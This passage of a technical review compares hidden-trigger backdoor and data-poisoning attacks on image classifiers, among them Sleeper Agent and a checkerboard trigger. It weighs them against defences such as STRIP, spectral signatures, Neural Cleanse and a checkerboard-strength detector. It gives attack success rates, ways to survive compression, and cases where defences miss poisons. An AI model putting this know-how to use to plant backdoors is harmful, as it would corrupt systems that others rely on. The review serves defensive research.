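When the defence finds the trigger, it often also restores the correct classification. It raised the share of patched source images classified correctly from 21 to 66 percent on ViT-Base and from 6 to 57 percent on CaiT. This matters to a defender who needs the system to keep working, since a detector such as STRIP can only reject the image.

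The accuracy loss among the transformers ranges from 2 points on ViT-Base to 11 on CaiT. On a clean image, the hottest region is usually part of the object, so the defence hides part of the object. Subramanya and colleagues recovered some of the loss by also covering the hottest region during training. For ViT-Base, this raised accuracy on clean source-class images under the defence from 73 to 76 percent and further reduced the attack's success, from 16 to 13 percent.

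The defender needs a rough idea of the trigger's size. When Subramanya and colleagues varied the black square from 10 to 70 pixels wide, the defence worked best at 30, but almost every size was better than no defence. Each image takes two passes through the network, which doubles the computing time. More fundamentally, the defence covers only one spot, so if an attacker in the field put up two stickers, one would remain visible.

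### Whether the trigger stays secret

People other than the attacker may be able to use the backdoor, although keeping the trigger out of the data is meant to prevent this. In the two-feature example, even a bright sticker on the frame could make the poisoned classifier label an ordinary mountain bike as an iPod.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, tested this on the original hidden-trigger attack. They started from the poisoned classifier and some test images, without the trigger or the training data, and built substitute triggers:

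1. Put a noise-removing network in front of the classifier, and average its answers over many noisy copies of each image. The combined classifier ignores faint pixel patterns.
2. Use projected gradient descent to make large changes to ordinary images until the combined classifier misreads them. Because faint patterns no longer work, the changes take the form of visible shapes and colours.
3. Have a person look for dense patches of distinctive colour in the altered images. Crop one of these patches, or fill a square with its main colour.
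4. Paste the result on other test images and check how often the original poisoned classifier is fooled.

The poisoned networks were AlexNets with only the last layer retrained, using 400 poisons. Sun and colleagues compared their substitutes with the real trigger, with the automated method MESA, and with patches cropped at random from the altered images.

| Trigger | Success with two classes | Success with five classes |
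|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own | 94.0% | 74.6% |
| Substitute chosen by a person | 99.8% | 82.3% |
| Substitute from MESA | 54.9% | 50.3% |
| Random crop | 14.9% | 14.3% |

The substitutes were at least about as good as the attacker's trigger, which undermines the idea that only the attacker can use the backdoor. They may not be better, because the tests used only 50 images for two classes and 200 for five, and the figures seem to come from the best of several candidates. Human judgement clearly contributed, since patches taken at random from the same altered images rarely worked.

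The weakness that the substitutes exploited came mainly from the poisoning. An attacker can also make a patch that fools an unpoisoned network, but when Sun and colleagues ran the same procedure on clean classifiers, the resulting patches caused few errors.

A well-chosen trigger does not reliably prevent this either. Sun and colleagues tested a panda-versus-airplane classifier with an ordinary BadNets backdoor, using a black-and-white square as the trigger so that its colours were already common in the clean pictures. The altered images no longer had obvious patches of colour, but crops from them still succeeded 89 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the real trigger.

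People can also use the procedure to detect poisoned classifiers. Sun and colleagues asked 15 people with basic knowledge of machine learning to identify which of 50 classifiers were poisoned. The classifiers came from TrojAI, a public benchmark of ordinary backdoors. The five people who used the full method were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the five who saw altered images made without the smoothing step and 52 percent, close to chance, for the five who saw only heatmaps.

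These experiments don't include Sleeper Agent, which appeared a year later. Neural Cleanse, an automated search for substitute triggers, failed against Sleeper Agent, but it looked only for patches that work on every class. A person using the smoothed images could look for one that works on the source class, so that failure may not mean that substitutes are harder to find for Sleeper Agent.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, study a related question: whether a network is safe once someone has removed its response to the known trigger. They tested four attacks, all of which put the trigger in the training data and change the labels, so their results apply to hidden triggers only by analogy. Their method also needs the original trigger. They compute the average features of clean images and of the same images with the trigger, and take the direction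 from one average to the other, $d$. They then alter each image $x$ to increase

$$-\ell(F(x), y_t) + \beta\, f(x)\cdot d ,$$

so that the network outputs the target class $y_t$ and the image's features also move the way the trigger would have moved them.

With changes of up to 32 per pixel, this succeeded at least 92 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. But projected gradient descent can also push networks without a backdoor into a chosen wrong class, so success alone is weak evidence that an altered image uses the backdoor. Abad and colleagues make this point and added the second term to tie the result to the backdoor. Their method computes the changes separately for each image. Sun and colleagues' substitute is a single patch that works on many images, which makes it much more useful to someone in front of a camera.

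The experiments on repaired networks are more relevant to a defender. One recent method reduced the success rate of the original triggers on CIFAR-10 to between 8 and 21 percent, but the altered images still worked 74 to 87 percent of the time. Another method, which fine-tunes the network to imitate a clean teacher, reduced the success rate to between 7 and 10 percent for the original triggers, but the altered images still worked 63 to 85 percent of the time. Dao and colleagues found that a repair of the second kind worked well against their physical hidden triggers. If they tested it only with the original objects, it may have left more of the backdoor in place than their results showed.

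### How much the tests can tell a defender

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published since 2018. Most tested their defence only on attacks with false labels, and over 73 percent of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Few papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, none of which used a hidden trigger, and found that a defence's performance varied substantially with the dataset, network and attack.

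The tests on hidden triggers avoid the problem of false labels but share the others. Souri and colleagues' nine results and EPIC's result on Sleeper Agent all come from CIFAR-10. The patch-blocking results come from ImageNet but cover only victims who retrain the last layer. Without a defence, Sleeper Agent succeeds only about half as often on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 figures can't be assumed to hold there.

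Who ran the test also matters. Saha and colleagues were presenting an attack, as were Souri and colleagues, so neither group had much reason to tune the defences. Saha and colleagues used the spectral filter's default threshold. Souri and colleagues got poor accuracy from activation clustering, which suggests that the defence could have been improved. EPIC, Friendly Noise and patch blocking come from researchers presenting defences, who had little reason to strengthen the attack. Souri and colleagues didn't adapt Sleeper Agent to the defences either. An attacker who knew that the victim used spectral signatures could add a penalty for poisons that stand out, which might raise the 37 percent success rate.

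Poisons can succeed more often when the model is trained for longer. In Yang and colleagues' tests without any defence, the same Witches' Brew poisons succeeded 25 percent of the time after 40 epochs and 45 percent after 200. Researchers often use the shorter schedule because some defences are too slow for the longer one, but a defence that looks adequate after 40 epochs may not be after 200.

According to the 2025 review, nearly 60 percent of published defences work on the finished model, about a third work during training, and fewer than 5 percent work only on the data beforehand or combine stages. Neural Cleanse and neuron pruning both work on the finished model, and neither gave a usable defence against Sleeper Agent. Methods such as EPIC require the training data and control of the training, so a victim who trains from scratch can use them but someone who only downloads the finished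 network cannot.

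## What hiding the trigger costs the attacker

An attacker who puts the trigger in the training data does not need feature collision or gradient matching. Hiding the trigger makes the attack less successful, and how much less depends mostly on how the victim trains the model.

### Frozen features

Saha and colleagues made the most direct comparison by repeating their main two-class test with BadNets poisons instead of their own. The table shows the share of patched source images that the poisoned model still classified correctly, so lower is better for the attacker.

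| Poisons | BadNets | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 42.4% | 43.7% |
| 200 | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| 400 | 22.3% | 21.4% |

The largest gap is 5 points, and with 400 poisons the hidden trigger did slightly better. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviations across class pairs, which are 13 to 17 points. The attacker lost almost nothing by giving up both the visible patch and the false labels.

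BadNets poisons give the last layer exactly the features that hidden-trigger poisons can only approximate, so the BadNets results are roughly the best that feature matching can achieve with the same number of poisons. With 100 poisons, even the BadNets model classified 42 percent of the patched images correctly, so most of the original attack's failures with that many poisons probably have little to do with hiding the trigger.

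Hiding the trigger takes longer. Saha and colleagues needed about five minutes on one graphics card to make 100 poisoned images, whereas pasting a patch on 100 images takes almost no time.

### A faint pattern in every poison

An attacker could give up much more by hiding the trigger when the victim trains from scratch. *Checkerboard* (2026) gives an idea of what an attacker can achieve by putting a faint trigger in the training data instead. Its trigger is a chessboard pattern that makes pixels alternately slightly brighter and slightly darker. The attacker adds the pattern to a few correctly labelled images of the target class, and later to any image they want the model to misread.

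The pattern comes from asking which fixed change would stand out most against the natural variation between photographs. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural images, a change $\delta$ stands out when $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$ is large, which means that photographs rarely vary in the direction of $\delta$. The attacker doesn't know $\Sigma$, so the paper replaces it with a general fact about photographs, that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If $g_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and equal in all three colours, the attacker wants to maximise

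$$\lambda \sum_{(i,j)} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2 ,$$

where the first sum covers every pair of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are any positive numbers.

A pair of adjacent pixels adds at most 4 to the first sum, when one pixel is at +1 and the other at −1. A two-by-two block has four adjacent pairs. Brightening all four pixels equally gives a sum of 0, and brightening one row while darkening the other gives 8. A checkerboard gives 16, because every pair differs. In an image of any size, only a checkerboard and its negative make every adjacent pair differ, so they are the only solutions.

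This shows that the pattern is unusual under that model of photographs, but a network might still fail to learn it. *Checkerboard* therefore compares eight patterns on CIFAR-10, each added to 20 training images with a bound of 10. The checkerboard succeeded 95.7 percent of the time, one-pixel vertical stripes 84 percent, a checkerboard of two-by-two blocks 34 percent, and random noise less than 1 percent. Placing a trigger in the data is not enough by itself, because success depends heavily on the pattern.

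### The comparison with Sleeper Agent

*Checkerboard* also tests Sleeper Agent and seven other attacks with bounded perturbations, most of which put a faint trigger in the training images. The victim was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The datasets were CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures; CelebA-8, which sorts photographs of faces into eight classes by makeup, smile and open mouth; and IN-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The perturbation bound was 16 on IN-100 and 10 on the others.

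| Dataset | Poisons | Share of target class | Checkerboard pattern | Sleeper Agent | Best of the seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 95.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 96.4% | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 100% | 36.1% | 47.8% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 40% | 83.8% | 0.0% | 57.7% |

Much of the large gap between the checkerboard and Sleeper Agent must be due to how well the checkerboard pattern works with very few poisons, rather than to hiding the trigger. Four of the seven other attacks also succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, including Turner and colleagues' label-consistent backdoor, which does put its trigger in the data.

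The budget also explains much of Sleeper Agent's poor result on CIFAR-10, since Souri and colleagues reached only 25 percent even with 50 poisons and a bound of 16.

The success rate of zero on IN-100 is harder to explain. The test used 520 poisons and a bound of 16, close to the settings with which Souri and colleagues reached 44 percent on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its poisons made up a larger share of the training data. This suggests that something about the test itself didn't suit the attack.

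One possible reason is the choice of classes. *Checkerboard* runs Sleeper Agent on only one pair of classes per dataset, always from class 1 to class 0, although the attack's success varies widely between pairs. Another possible reason is the strength of the trigger. In the paper's main test, the trigger is only as strong as the changes to the training images, and in a second test it is 1.5 times as strong. The paper reports a score for Sleeper Agent in both tests, but that attack normally uses an opaque patch. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers faded the patch to fit these limits. If they did, the network would have had little to respond to.

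Other conditions favoured Sleeper Agent. Its surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. The researchers also scored the attack only on images from its source class, whereas the checkerboard had to work on images from every class except the target.

A further test on CIFAR-10 gives every attack 500 poisons and uses the settings that each attack's inventors published:

| Attack | Success with 500 poisons |
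|---|---|
| Checkerboard pattern, bound of 16 | 100% |
| BAAT (edits visible attributes of the picture) | 95.1% |
| GenBound | 93.1% |
| SIG (faint wavy stripes) | 92.5% |
| COMBAT | 92.2% |
| Hybrid | 90.5% |
| Invisible Poison | 73.1% |
| Sleeper Agent | 61.3% |
| Narcissus | 50.1% |
| Turner and colleagues' backdoor | 23.1% |

The attacks had different limits on how much they could change an image, so the order is only a rough guide. Sleeper Agent's 61 percent is well below the 85 percent that Souri and colleagues measured, but their figure is an average over 24 class pairs, and a single pair could easily fall that far below it. Even at 85 percent, Sleeper Agent would rank below six of the other nine attacks, although they have to work on every class, which is harder.

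Hiding the trigger from a network trained from scratch therefore seems to lower the attack's success rate, but at this budget the drop is closer to 10 or 15 points than to 95. Hiding the trigger is a much greater handicap when the attacker can alter only a few images. A single CIFAR-10 image with the checkerboard, at a bound of 10, gave 74 percent success. In Souri and colleagues' experiments, Sleeper Agent needed 250 poisons and a bound of 16 to do about as well.

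*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* reports another test of Sleeper Agent, on six small datasets with a fifth of the target class poisoned. The average success rate was 4.2 percent, but this is a poor measure of the attack because the researchers made the poisons for one source class and then counted images from every class except the target. A backdoor that always worked on its source class and never on the others would score one in nine, or about 11 percent, with ten classes, and about half a percent with the 196 classes of the study's car dataset.

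On a version of CIFAR-10 with only 100 images per class, Sleeper Agent scored 10.4 percent. The attack may have worked nearly every time on the source class, or a network trained on only 1,000 images may have made many ordinary mistakes. Putting a BadNets patch on correctly labelled images also scored low, averaging 6 percent, so the study gives no reason to blame the hidden trigger for Sleeper Agent's low score.

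### Time and knowledge

*Checkerboard* reports that Sleeper Agent and the other attacks that train a surrogate or optimise their poisons generally took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds (about 17 minutes to 28 hours) on one graphics card. The checkerboard attack took less than a tenth of a second on every dataset. SIG was just as fast, so the time saved comes from using a formula instead of a search. Most of the slow attacks also put a trigger in the training data, so hiding the trigger can't be what makes them slow.

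Even a day of computing on one graphics card is unlikely to stop a determined attacker, and the knowledge an attack requires may matter more. Sleeper Agent requires images of the source class, enough similar data to train a surrogate, and a reasonable guess at the victim's architecture. The checkerboard attack requires only some images of the target class. With 20 poisons, the same checkerboard pattern succeeded between 89 and 99 percent of the time on four convolutional networks trained from scratch, but only 50 and 36 percent of the time on two transformers. Using 100 poisons raised the transformer rates to 76 and 54 percent.

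The pattern has to survive until the classifier reads the image. It changes from one pixel to the next, so even mild compression can remove it. Saving the images as JPEG files at quality 85 reduced the attack's success rate to less than 1 percent on both CIFAR-10 and IN-100. To resist compression, the attacker can make the pattern from two-by-two pixel blocks and use more poisons. On CIFAR-10, with 100 poisons and the same compression, this attack succeeded 48 percent of the time, or 98 percent with the trigger at double strength. The attacker still has to edit the image file before the classifier reads it, and can't just put a sticker on an object.

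An attacker who wants to use a sticker has more reason to hide the trigger. An opaque patch changes pixel values by far more than 16, so it can't appear in a training image if changes are limited to that amount. When Souri and colleagues faded the patch to fit the limit, Turner and colleagues' backdoor nearly always failed. Gradient matching lets the attacker make faint changes to the training images and still use a conspicuous trigger, which none of the faint-pattern attacks in the *Checkerboard* comparison allows.

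### What a missing trigger still protects

Attackers don't need to hide the trigger to get past common defences. The spectral signatures defence discarded 15 percent of the clean images on CIFAR-10 but none of the 20 checkerboard poisons, and it also missed every poison on IN-100. Neural Cleanse gave the poisoned models anomaly scores of 0.96 and 1.12, well below its threshold of 2. Sleeper Agent also passed Neural Cleanse, but spectral signatures cut its success by more than half. The number of poisons may explain this difference more than the trigger does, since 20 faintly altered images in a class of 5,000 barely affect the class's statistics.

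These defences look for the effects of poisoning without knowing what the trigger is. A defender who suspects a checkerboard can search for it directly. For an image with $n$ pixels, with $x_{u,v}$ as the value in row $u$ and column $v$, the strength of the pattern is

$$c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{u,v} (-1)^{u+v}\, x_{u,v} .$$

If a block of four pixels has values of 100 and 102 in the top row and 101 and 103 in the bottom row, its checkerboard strength is $(100 - 102 - 101 + 103)/4 = 0$. Adding a checkerboard of strength 10 changes the top row to 110 and 92 and the bottom row to 91 and 113, so the result becomes $(110 - 92 - 91 + 113)/4 = 10$. Neighbouring pixels in most photographs nearly cancel in this calculation, so it could probably pick the poisoned images out of a whole training set.

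*Checkerboard* tests the calculation only on inputs to the finished model, where the defender measures the pattern in each input and subtracts it before classification. This lowered the attack's success to 50 percent on CIFAR-10 and 53 percent on IN-100, but doubling the strength of the trigger brought it back to 89 and 85 percent. Rejecting any input with an unusually strong pattern might work better than subtracting the pattern, because a stronger trigger would be easier to catch.

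A defender who doesn't know about the checkerboard might still discover it by finding an unaltered copy of a poisoned photograph and subtracting it from the poisoned version, which reveals the trigger almost exactly. The same subtraction on a Sleeper Agent poison gives a perturbation made for that one photograph. The perturbation may contain traces of the trigger, like the outlines of sunglasses in Dao and colleagues' altered faces, but it is not a copy of the trigger that someone could paste onto another image.

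Saha and colleagues argue that keeping the trigger secret leaves the defender too little time, because the trigger first appears when the attack is already under way. But their attack protects the attacker less than this suggests, since Sun and colleagues built substitute triggers using only the poisoned classifier. That method requires a trained model, so someone who has only the dataset would first have to train a network on it.

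A hidden trigger is most useful to people who have to hand over the entire dataset, such as owners who mark their data. A company that found a checkerboard in the images could filter it out of the training data and the owner's test queries. Searching the images would not reveal the keys used in *Data Taggants*.
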